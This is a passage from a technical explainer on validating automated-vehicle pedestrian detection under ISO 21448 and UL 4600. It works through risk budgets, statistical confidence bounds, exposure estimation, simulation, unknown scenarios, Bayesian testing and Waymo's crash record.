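A limit on a pattern can become an acceptance criterion for the learned component itself. Developers can work backward from the hourly limit to the tolerable number of consecutive misses that Burton wants in a pedestrian requirement. Suppose they allot 4 × 10⁻⁶ of the hourly limit to low sun, and the car encounters a pedestrian stepping off the kerb in low sun 2 × 10⁻³ times per hour. They can then tolerate two failures in 1,000 encounters. The requirement might be that, in at least 998 of 1,000 such encounters, the detector finds the pedestrian in two successive images before the car is 20 metres away.

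The requirement holds only for a particular camera, a clean windscreen and the tracker that the developers analysed. If another team changes the tracker to require three detections in a row, the unchanged detector may no longer be good enough.

The testers also have to decide what counts as detecting a pedestrian. They usually compare the detector's box with one that a person has drawn, and divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A slightly misplaced box counts as a detection if they require a ratio of at least 0.5 but as a miss if they require 0.7, although the car might brake in exactly the same way.

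Finally, the failures must not be concentrated in a small group of people. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a detector could miss one wheelchair user in five and still fail in only two of 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. The requirement therefore needs a separate limit for each group that the detector might treat differently.

### Adding up the conditions

Putze and colleagues propose an inequality to replace the single product in Annex C.2 of ISO 21448:

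P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

The sum runs over every listed combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H. In the low-sun case, T is the low sun, B is the failure to slow, E is the pedestrian being on a collision course and H is a serious injury. Each factor is conditional on everything before it in the chain.

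The right-hand side is an upper bound because it can count the same injury twice. If the car hits someone in dark clothes at night who also has an unusual outline, the injury is counted under both conditions. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities (the Bonferroni inequality). If two conditions each contributed 5 × 10⁻⁶ and shared 10⁻⁶, the true figure would be 9 × 10⁻⁶ and the sum 10⁻⁵. Developers can get a tighter figure by subtracting the overlaps, but then they have to estimate those as well.

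The bound covers only the listed conditions. Putze and colleagues assume that the harm results only from an identified combination, so a condition that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is.

The estimate can also leave out risk from combinations of listed conditions. Suppose the engineers test the detector on dark clothing using only mannequins of ordinary shape, and on unusual outlines only in daylight. If the detector does far worse when the two conditions coincide, neither test includes those misses, and the sum of the estimated risks could be lower than the true risk from the listed conditions. To avoid this, the tests for each condition have to include the other conditions about as often as they occur on the road.

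In the running example, suppose the developers have fitted a better camera and retrained the detector, but three triggering conditions remain. The unusual outlines are those of people carrying mattresses or pushing loaded handcarts, for example. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Encounters per hour | Probability of failing to slow | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
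| Dark clothing at night | 1 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unusual outline | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves 8 × 10⁻⁶ for unlisted conditions. The table contains only the first two factors of the inequality, with a rate per hour in place of the probability P(T). The limit already includes the other two, on the assumption that one in 200 failures to slow seriously injures someone. If that share were one in 100 at night, the developers would have to double the second row, which would raise the total to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

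### How far to trust the total

The car encounters a person with an unusual outline only once in 10,000 hours, but this condition contributes as much to the total as dark clothing, which the car encounters a hundred times as often. The developers also know least about this condition. If the probability of 5 × 10⁻² comes from 2 misses in 40 trials, its 95% upper bound is about 0.15, because a detector that missed 15% of such people would have about a 5% chance of missing 2 or fewer in 40. With 0.15 in the table, the third row rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the total to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the limit.

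More trials could settle the question. With 10 misses in 200, the estimate would still be 5%, but the upper bound would fall to about 8.3% and the total to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The 200 trials have to differ from one another, however. If the team uses the same two mannequins throughout, it tests two outlines 100 times each, which is much weaker evidence than testing 200 outlines because misses tend to persist when the outline is the same.

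Using an upper bound for one row and plain estimates for the others would be inconsistent. If the developers use 95% upper bounds in all three rows, the probability that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%, so they can claim only 85% confidence in the total. To claim 95%, they could use bounds of about 98.3% in each row, which would raise the 0.15 to about 0.18. This method is cautious because all three estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once.

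The encounter rates are estimates too. According to Betschinske and colleagues, Annex C.6.3.2 of ISO 21448 multiplies the frequency of a triggering condition by the probability of hazardous behaviour when the condition occurs, and lets developers estimate the two separately. If the first estimate has a probability α₁ of being wrong and the second has a probability α₂, the confidence in the product is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). Developers can also make the estimates in sequence, using the upper bound of the first to set the target for the second.

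Suppose the developers counted 20 low-sun encounters in 10,000 recorded hours. The estimated rate is 2 × 10⁻³ per hour, with a 97.5% upper bound of about 3.1 × 10⁻³. At that upper bound, the car may fail in only 1.3 of 1,000 encounters, instead of 2, to stay within the 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour allotted to low sun. Showing this, again with 97.5% confidence, would take about 2,850 encounters without a failure. That is far less work than 150,000 hours of driving, but a car that fails once in 1,000 encounters would pass the test only about 6% of the time. The developers would need a better detector, a larger allotment for low sun or a longer test that permits some failures.

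A statistical interval covers only the uncertainty from random sampling. *When and How Severely* gives a 95% interval for each scenario's noise limit by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the limit from many random resamples of the same test results. This interval is useful, but it would be just as narrow if all the tests were unlike real traffic.

Developers should find out which figures matter before refining them all. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) estimates an accident rate when dangerous surroundings and perception failures make each other more likely. In its example, some parameters had only minor effects, while others needed careful attention. In the table above, if the true failure probability in low sun were 50% higher than the estimate, the total would rise by only 10⁻⁶, so the next month of testing should focus on unusual outlines.

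### When a second sensor lowers the risk

Some of the figures in the table may depend on redundancy. Suppose the camera misses 1% of people in dark clothing at night, and a radar that can trigger braking on its own misses 5%. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the person in 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of these encounters, the figure in the second row.

The calculation requires the share of people missed by the camera whom the radar also misses. A child beside a parked van may be hard for both sensors to detect, since the van hides most of the child from the camera and its strong radar echo masks the child's weak one. If the radar misses 20% of the people whom the camera misses, both fail in 2 × 10⁻³ of encounters, and dark clothing alone uses up the whole limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

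ISO 21448 allows developers to reduce testing by using redundant channels, but Betschinske and colleagues stress that developers must first look for weaknesses the channels share. The researchers describe two statistical models. The binomial model treats the sensors' errors as independent, while the beta-binomial model includes a term for errors that occur together. Developers have to measure the size of that term, and if the camera misses 1% of the people it encounters, they need about 10,000 encounters to collect 100 misses.

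### How often the car meets a condition

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) expresses exposure as either a rate, such as once per hour, or a share of driving time, such as 1%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that a rate of encounters is multiplied by the probability of failure per encounter, while a share of time is multiplied by the rate of failure during that time.

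Confusing the share of time a condition is present with the rate of encounters can produce a plausible but wrong answer. Suppose the car spends 0.25% of its time driving towards a low sun and meets 0.8 pedestrians stepping off the kerb per hour. That gives 2 × 10⁻³ encounters per hour and, at one failure per 1,000 encounters, 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. Someone who multiplied the 0.25% directly by one in 1,000 would get 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is close to the correct figure. On a shopping street with eight such pedestrians per hour, the correct answer would rise to 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the mistaken method would still give 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

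The 0.25% might come from weather records and a map. If the sun is low and unclouded for 3% of the driving time, and streets run equally in all directions, the car faces within 15 degrees of the sun for a twelfth of that time. But in a city with a long east–west main road, the fraction might be a quarter. Low sun also coincides with the evening rush hour, when twice as many people as average may be crossing. Together these would multiply the encounters by six, to 1.2 × 10⁻² per hour, and bring the total for all three conditions to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. A weather station also measures sunshine at only one place, so its records don't show whether buildings shade the street.

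Recorded traffic avoids some of these problems because it captures the sun, the street and the pedestrians together. However, it may contain too few examples of rare conditions to estimate their rates precisely. In 20,000 hours of recordings, the developers would expect to find two people with unusual outlines, and the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about three times the estimate. If the developers used a detector to search the recordings for pedestrians, the count will also leave out people who are hard to detect, who are the ones they want to count. They can check for this by having people search a random sample by hand.

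The recordings may also come from the wrong kind of driving. De Gelder and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that Betschinske and colleagues reduce to four steps:

1. Identify the scenarios that the ODD contains.
2. Determine how many times per hour the car will meet each one.
3. Simulate the car's response.
4. Calculate the expected number of undesired events.

According to Putze and colleagues, the case study took exposure from recordings of experienced drivers on a prescribed route, and severity and controllability from simulations. They repeat their objection that exposure depends on the system. For example, an automated car may leave larger gaps than a human driver, so other drivers will cut in more often. They also note that the simulations included two triggering conditions without considering how probable these were. If every simulated run takes place in glare, the result is the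 risk of driving in glare, which has to be multiplied by the share of driving that happens in glare before it is of much use for estimating the risk per hour. Still, the case study showed that the calculation can run from start to finish on real data. De Gelder and colleagues themselves concluded that finding the relevant scenario categories needs more research.

### How often the car then fails

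Staged tests use the real car and can repeat a rare encounter many times. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that a test track is much simpler than a street, that coordinating several moving actors precisely is difficult, and that nobody can reproduce the weather. On a track without parked cars, shop windows or other pedestrians, the detector may find a mannequin more easily than it would find the old man. A stiff or badly painted mannequin could instead be harder to detect than he would be.

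Test teams also favor difficult cases, which distorts the average failure rate unless they correct for it. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing* does this by weighting each concrete scenario, with its exact speeds and positions, by its approximate real-world probability. Suppose the sun is between 2° and 4° above the horizon in 10% of low-sun encounters, and the team does half of its 4,000 runs in that range. The car fails in 11 of those 2,000 runs and in 1 of the other 2,000. The raw failure rate is 12 in 4,000, or 0.3%. The weighted rate is 0.1 × 0.55% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.1%, which is the value in the table.

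The single failure in the easier runs accounts for nearly half of that result, so one failure more or fewer would change it a lot. Deliberately oversampling difficult cases, which statisticians call importance sampling, saves many runs, provided the team knows the real-world weights. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that applies it to choosing routes for road tests, where a single route involves too many variables to weight easily.

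Replaying recordings through new software is common in the industry and needs no new driving. It is suitable for testing a retrained detector with the same camera, but if the developers change the camera's resolution or mounting position, the old recordings no longer match what the camera would record. In 2021 the supplier ZF advertised a system that converts recordings to match new sensors, but Betschinske and colleagues found no detailed public information about it. Old recordings also lack newer kinds of traffic, such as electric scooters.

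Simulation can produce thousands of encounters overnight. But according to Betschinske and colleagues, models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not yet accurate enough to replace road tests completely, and small inaccuracies can grow as they pass through the system. Simulation studies also test separate values, such as sun heights of 4° and 5°, on the assumption that nothing unexpected happens in between. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that this is not generally true.

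A simulator can be reliable for one purpose and poor for another. Czarnecki and Kuwajima deleted detections from the detector's output, so their result did not depend on realistic images. It depended on how well the simulator reproduced braking, which they had compared with the real car on a test track. Their experiment is good evidence that 27 missed frames cause a crash, but it provides no evidence about how often glare causes 27 missed frames. A team could sensibly use simulation to study the consequences of missed detections and real images to estimate their frequency.

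Until recently there was no international agreement on how to judge a simulator. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on 5 November 2026 that ISO had issued ISO/PAS 34506:2026, on the qualification of virtual test environments. It is a publicly available specification, as the first SOTIF document was in 2019. Qualification has three levels: how well the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it and how the testers use it. The third level matters for cases like the one above, in which a team might use a simulator for glare because it simulates braking well.

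The specification supports two recently adopted sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that their test environments are credible. A manufacturer can use the specification's new method as part of its evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185, but still has to meet the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the specification, told Highways News that Wayve hopes the specification will develop further to cover the latest simulation methods.

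To find out how far off a simulator's failure rates are, a team has to run the same encounters in the simulator and on a track, even if the simulator has been qualified. At a rate of one failure in 1,000, 500 encounters on the track would probably produce no failures to compare, but the team can compare something that every run provides, such as the distance at which the tracker first confirms the pedestrian. If that distance averages 38 metres in the simulator and 34 metres on the track, the simulator is too easy, and its estimate of one failure in 1,000 is probably too low.

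## Bounding the risk from conditions nobody has listed

The three triggering conditions in the running example add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ failures to slow per hour, against a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining 8 × 10⁻⁶ is an allowance for Area 3, the hazardous scenarios that the developers do not know about. The sum covers only listed conditions, so developers cannot tell from it whether the failure rate from Area 3 stays within that allowance.

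Betschinske and colleagues summarise clause 11 of ISO 21448 as requiring developers to demonstrate that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3) meets the acceptance criteria. In their reading, evaluating this risk involves quantifying it, and all the principles ISO lists for setting the criteria are quantitative. Putze and colleagues, by contrast, found no duty to quantify risk in the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and validation strategy. If they are right, a reasoned argument that Area 3 is sufficiently small may be enough. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes clause 11 as an exploration to uncover unknown unsafe scenarios, which is a different task from demonstrating that the risk is acceptable. A month of driving that reveals three new conditions would succeed as exploration, but it would weaken a claim that few conditions remain.

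Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 21448 assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment to avoid unreasonable risk. Whether developers can do this is partly a statistical question.

### Not knowing a number and not knowing what to count

The developers are uncertain how often their car fails to slow for people with unusual outlines, but they have identified this rate as something to measure. After 2 misses in 40 trials, they can put an interval around it and narrow that interval with more trials.

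Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots surrounded by reflections of red lights. Until someone thinks of this case, the table has no row for it, and nobody can stage 40 trials of it. The developers don't know what to measure, and more trials of the listed conditions will not help.

Testing on ordinary roads avoids part of this difficulty. If the test cars drive where and when customers will, they meet unlisted conditions as often as customers' cars will. The developers can then count failures without knowing in advance what will cause them.

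### Driving without an unlisted failure

To show with 95% confidence that unlisted conditions cause failures to slow at a rate below 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the stopping rule for event-free tests requires 3 / (8 × 10⁻⁶), or about 370,000, hours of driving without such a failure. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need just over a year.

Driving 150,000 hours without any failure would show that the car meets the whole limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, unlisted conditions included, but this car would probably fail that shorter test. Its listed conditions alone would cause 1.8 failures on average in that time, so its chance of finishing without one is at most 17%. The longer test ignores failures from listed conditions, and a car with an unlisted rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would pass it 69% of the time.

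Someone has to sort the failures by whether a listed condition caused them. In 370,000 hours the developers should expect four or five failures from listed conditions. A team that wants to pass will be tempted to attribute a miss at dusk to "low sun", a listed condition. Each condition on the list therefore needs an exact range, fixed before the test starts, and someone outside the team should sort the failures.

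The allowance also depends on how well the developers know the listed risks. If they use the upper bound they would have after 200 trials with unusual outlines, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, only 5 × 10⁻⁶ remains for unlisted conditions, and the test takes about 600,000 hours.

All these figures rest on the Poisson assumptions of a constant rate and independent failures, which road testing can violate in several ways.

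The test routes may not represent customers' driving. Suppose half of the unlisted risk arises on country lanes, which make up 10% of customers' driving but only 1% of the test. The test cars would then meet unlisted failures at 60% of the customers' rate, and 370,000 event-free hours would support a limit of only 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. A test that runs from April to October contains no snow, so it can't bound the risk from snow, however many hours it covers.

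The software may change before the fleet has driven 370,000 hours. If the developers release a new version every two weeks, the 100 cars drive 14,000 hours with each one, so that total would span about 26 versions. Adding up those hours assumes that no version was worse than its predecessors, which retraining does not guarantee.

Failures may come in clusters. If a street festival fills a district with people in inflatable costumes, ten cars might fail on the same evening. When failures come ten at a time, the test has only a tenth as many chances to reveal them, so reaching the same confidence takes ten times as many hours, or about 3.7 million.

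The failure count may be wrong. A car that misses a pedestrian does not record the miss, and if the person steps back in time, nobody may notice. If reviewers find only half of the failures, a test with no recorded failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate twice as high as if they found them all. Safety drivers also obscure failures by braking before anyone can see whether the car would have slowed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a similar problem for a software monitor that intervenes, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Testers have to reconstruct from the recording what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their simulation model.

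Despite these weaknesses, Betschinske and colleagues found no alternative that can fully replace field testing, and no wide agreement on how much of it is enough. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggested that about as much test driving as for current Level 2 systems "seems appropriate" for Level 3. The usual derivation, applied to Level 3, requires more test driving than anyone could feasibly do.

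### Estimating what remains from the rate of discovery

The developers can learn something from how often they meet a kind of condition for the first time, long before they have driven 370,000 hours. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method for this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet seen.

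Suppose that condition *j* turns up at random λ_j times per hour. After *T* hours, the expected number of conditions seen exactly once is Σ λ_j *T* e^(−λ_j *T*). The expected combined rate of the conditions not yet seen is Σ λ_j e^(−λ_j *T*). The first expression is *T* times the second, so the number of conditions seen exactly once, N₁, gives an estimate of the unseen rate:

rate of new conditions ≈ N₁ / *T*

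If reviewers of 10,000 hours of recordings find 12 kinds of condition that each occurred once, new kinds are appearing at a rate of about 12 / 10,000 = 1.2 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one every 830 hours. Kinds seen more than once do not enter the formula. The estimate is rough, because the count could easily have been 8 or 16, but the team can check it over the next 1,000 hours, when it should find about one new kind. If the estimate is right, the probability of finding five or more is below 1%, so that result would suggest that the routes had changed or that the reviewers were using different definitions.

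The estimate depends heavily on how the reviewers define the categories. They could count a man with a mattress, a woman with a handcart and a child with a kite as three new kinds, or as three more cases of one existing kind, "unusual outline". If the categories are fine enough, every encounter is unique and the method predicts that every future encounter will be new, while a single category called "pedestrian" would reduce the estimate to zero. A sensible rule is to settle the categories before counting, and to merge two cases only if the detector has trouble with both for the same reason.

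The formula also doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds are. If they arrive at 1.2 × 10⁻³ per hour, they fit within the allowance of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour only if the car fails to slow for at most one in 150. If it fails for 5%, as it does with unusual outlines, they contribute 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, three times the limit for the whole car. The team can test the detector on its 12 recordings, but even success on all of them would be compatible with a failure share of 22%.

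Counting only the conditions in which the car actually failed would remove the guesswork, but 10,000 hours will probably reveal no new ones, and the formula would then give an unseen risk of zero. In fact, 10,000 event-free hours support only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, nearly 40 times the allowance. The rate of discovery can therefore help testers decide whether to keep searching, but it cannot replace the long test.

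### When rare conditions add up

Many rare conditions can together pose a large risk. If there were 50,000 conditions that a car met once each in 100 million hours, it would meet one of them every 2,000 hours on average. If it failed to slow in 5% of those encounters, they would cause 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is more than the car's entire limit. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare kinds of event make up a large part of the total.

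Koopman (2018), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used two imaginary cars to illustrate the consequence for testing. Each has an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion test miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
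| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the developers fix what they saw | With luck, none left to find | 1.01 million |

If two teams each record about 1,000 surprises in road testing and fix every one, one car could become safe while the other, which faces a heavy tail of rare surprises, hardly improves. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a short post by Koopman, concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to SOTIF, warning that discovering enough unknown hazardous scenarios might be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence about known ones supports release.

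The Turing–Good estimate can distinguish the two cars because the first fleet would almost certainly have no kind of surprise that it had met only once, whereas the second would have about 990. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, which is Koopman's figure for the second car after all its repairs. Koopman's slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and a developer with good records can use the estimate to find out which car's situation is closer to its own. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from traffic data.

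One reply to the argument is that repairs can generalise. Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise, but new training images of people carrying mattresses may also help with people carrying doors. If each of the 1,000 fixes removed 50 kinds, half the tail would disappear and the interval would double to two million miles. Koopman's post says that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. But retraining can also add weaknesses.

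The title of Liu and Feng (2022), *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, puts the emphasis on rarity: dangerous events make up so little of ordinary driving that the data contain little to learn or measure from. The usual account of the long tail instead emphasizes the seemingly endless series of improbable scenarios that a car has to handle. If rarity is the main obstacle, simulation that concentrates on dangerous moments can help a great deal. It helps less with Koopman's problem, because engineers can only oversample situations that their simulator can produce.

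A car could also respond safely to surprises it has no specific fix for, by detecting that a scene is unfamiliar and then slowing down, stopping or asking a person for help. Koopman called for cars that can detect surprises in a 2018 post. In a later article he described remote assistance as the "unlikely hero", but warned that the industry needs to get serious about how effective it is. This approach works for a blocked road or a confusing set of cones. It does little for the old man in the grey coat, because when the detector reports an empty street with no sign of difficulty, nothing triggers a request for help.

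The heavy-tail argument is strong against the claim that a car is safe because its developers have fixed every problem they found, but it does not affect evidence from event-free driving in the same way. A representative test counts failures from all causes together, so 100,000 rare causes produce as many failures as 100 common ones with the same total rate. The second of Koopman's cars would rightly still fail such a test after its repairs.

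### What scenario coverage measures

ISO 21448 also calls for test methods that give "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", as Betschinske and colleagues quote it. Developers can measure coverage as the share of catalogued scenarios, combinations of factors, or streets in the ODD that they have tested. For neural networks, they can also measure neuron coverage, the share of the network's internal units that at least one test activates.

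None of these percentages is a probability of safe behaviour. Suppose a team has tested 990 of the 1,000 scenarios in its catalogue. The ten untested ones might account for a third of all driving, or for most of the danger. The car may also have failed some of the scenarios that were tested. Coverage also depends on which scenarios the team chooses to list. Adding 1,000 easy scenarios and testing them all raises coverage to 99.5% without making the car any safer, and adding a newly discovered condition lowers coverage until the team tests it.

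Weighting each scenario by its frequency on the road is an improvement. In the 10,000 hours of recordings, at 0.8 pedestrians stepping off the kerb per hour, the car meets 8,000 of them. If the catalogue contains every kind of condition seen so far, and 12 of those kinds occurred only once, it covers an estimated 99.85% of future encounters, which is the probability that the next encounter will be of a familiar kind. The remaining 0.15% is 150 times the allowance for unlisted failures, which is one in 100,000 encounters.

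Coverage is most informative when it is low. If the team has never tested the car on a third of the streets where it will drive, the evidence has a clear gap that is easy to act on. High coverage shows only that the team has tested most of the conditions it knew how to define.

### What a prior belief can buy

Developers usually have some evidence about a car before its road test, such as simulation results or conventional checks of a simple emergency-braking system. Bayesian inference uses this evidence to set a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before the test. Updating the prior with the test results gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, whereas the 95% in an event-free test is not a probability of this kind.

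The prior is the weak point because few people can justify a complete distribution, so analysts often choose one that is mathematically convenient. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that this adds assumptions nobody intended, and that with few or no failures the result depends heavily on them. They address this with conservative Bayesian inference. Lorenzo Strigini, one of those colleagues, and Bev Littlewood had argued in 1993 that failure-free testing alone cannot feasibly support very high reliability claims.

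The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many distributions fit this statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. After a failure-free test, the worst case has only two possibilities. With probability θ the rate is exactly ε, the worst value that still meets the goal, and otherwise it lies just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to claim. For rare failures, the amount of failure-free driving needed for a final confidence *c* is then approximately

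*n* = ln[ *c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ) ] / (*p* − ε)

In the running example, *p* is 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Suppose the engineering goal is a hundredth of that and the assessor wants 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 650,000 |
| 50% | About 370,000 |
| 90% | About 94,000 |
| 95% | None |

With a prior confidence θ of 50%, the method needs about as much driving as the ordinary test. At 90% it needs a quarter as much, and a slightly higher θ makes the test unnecessary, so an assessor should examine the evidence for θ as closely as the driving record. If a team claimed 90% when its evidence justified only 50%, it would stop after 94,000 hours, when the justified confidence would be only 68%.

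Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving θ from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and from safety subsystems simple enough to verify without relying on machine learning. This is reasonable for an independent braking system but much harder for the unlisted weaknesses of a learned detector, because there is no established way to prove the detector's design correct and its known record covers only the conditions that people thought to test. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, describes a Bayesian estimate of residual risk in which a lack of evidence counts against release. The company says this pushes its engineers to test scenarios they have explored too little. It is a good rule, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to assign to an untested scenario.

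No prior of this kind supports a claim of a failure rate below the engineering goal. In the example, a billion hours without a failure would not justify a claim below 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, because the assessor has stated no belief about how the probability is distributed below that value.

The method also requires many miles of driving once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death, an assessor with a prior confidence of 90% needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile. An assessor who starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally plausible, needs 1.15 billion.

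Changing a car's software or city reduces the value of its earlier driving as evidence. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support its safety claim. If the assessor is certain that a new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the original version did. It can need more because the assessor started with a strong belief that the old version met its goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse than the old.

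A conservative assumption can still lead to an optimistic conclusion. Zhao and colleagues show that a worst-case prior for one measure, such as the average failure rate, can give an optimistic answer for another. Salako and Muhammad find that coarse records can cause the same problem. If a log records that a classifier was wrong four times but not whether each error was a miss or a false alarm, even an analysis meant to be conservative can produce a dangerously optimistic claim. A test log for the low-sun car should therefore record failures to slow separately from unnecessary braking.

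### From 275 million miles to present fleets

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They calculated that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Zhao and colleagues find that the distance falls to 69 million miles given a prior confidence of 90% that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, but rises to 476 million miles if that prior confidence is 10%.

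Kalra and Paddock treat 275 million miles as a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which a fleet with the human rate would be involved in about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. They conclude that developers could not establish safety through test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

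Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's headline figure. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
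|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that the benchmark predicts. Waymo also counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 predicted.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study with a smaller sample, found a similar result. The three researchers, who work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' Level 4 vehicles. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. This makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, because companies have had to report contacts that most drivers would ignore. In about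 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Crashes known to have injured someone were 81% less frequent. The severity of seven of the 64 crashes was unknown, but even if all seven caused injuries, the injury-crash rate would still be about 72% lower.

There is therefore strong evidence that this fleet has fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the same kinds of street, though both analyses acknowledge limits. The mileage figures come from Waymo, the comparison excludes freeways, and the cities have little snow. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so it is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the European rules. IIHS's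 president, David Harkey, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

In the places that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At this rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of none. Waymo had none in that period, which is very weak evidence that it causes fewer deaths. Over 271 million miles, the average would be about six. A fleet no better than human drivers would still have a 6% chance of two or fewer, so only a count of zero or one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Waymo says that it has not driven enough to show a significant difference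 in deaths, and it does not report them separately.

Waymo has driven the distance in RAND's test but has not passed the test, which requires one unchanged system to drive 275 million miles without a death, in conditions like those of the whole country. Waymo's total combines many software releases, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. RAND also asked what developers could show before release, whereas most of these miles come from a service already carrying passengers. Waymo makes the same distinction, using its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough and the crash statistics to check that process afterwards.

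We can infer even less from these figures about the perception component alone. A crash rate depends on the whole vehicle, including its lidar, radar and planner, and on the remote staff who advise it and the pedestrians who move out of its way. The seven pedestrian crashes may include some in which the car detected the person but could not stop, and they exclude every missed detection that did no harm. The record does bound the harm from missed detections, because with 95% confidence this fleet has less than about one pedestrian-injury crash per 20 million miles from all causes. But a detector could miss people far more often without adding to the count, as long as another sensor found them. A manufacturer that put the same camera network into a car without lidar could not use Waymo's record as evidence of how often that car would fail to slow for a pedestrian.

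## Building and judging the safety case under UL 4600

The developers of the low-sun car now have a limit on serious injuries, an estimate of the risk from listed conditions and a plan for a long test drive. To decide whether to release the car, they have to combine these into an argument that someone else can check. UL 4600 sets criteria for judging that argument, not the car. "We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020).

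### Claims, prompts and assessors

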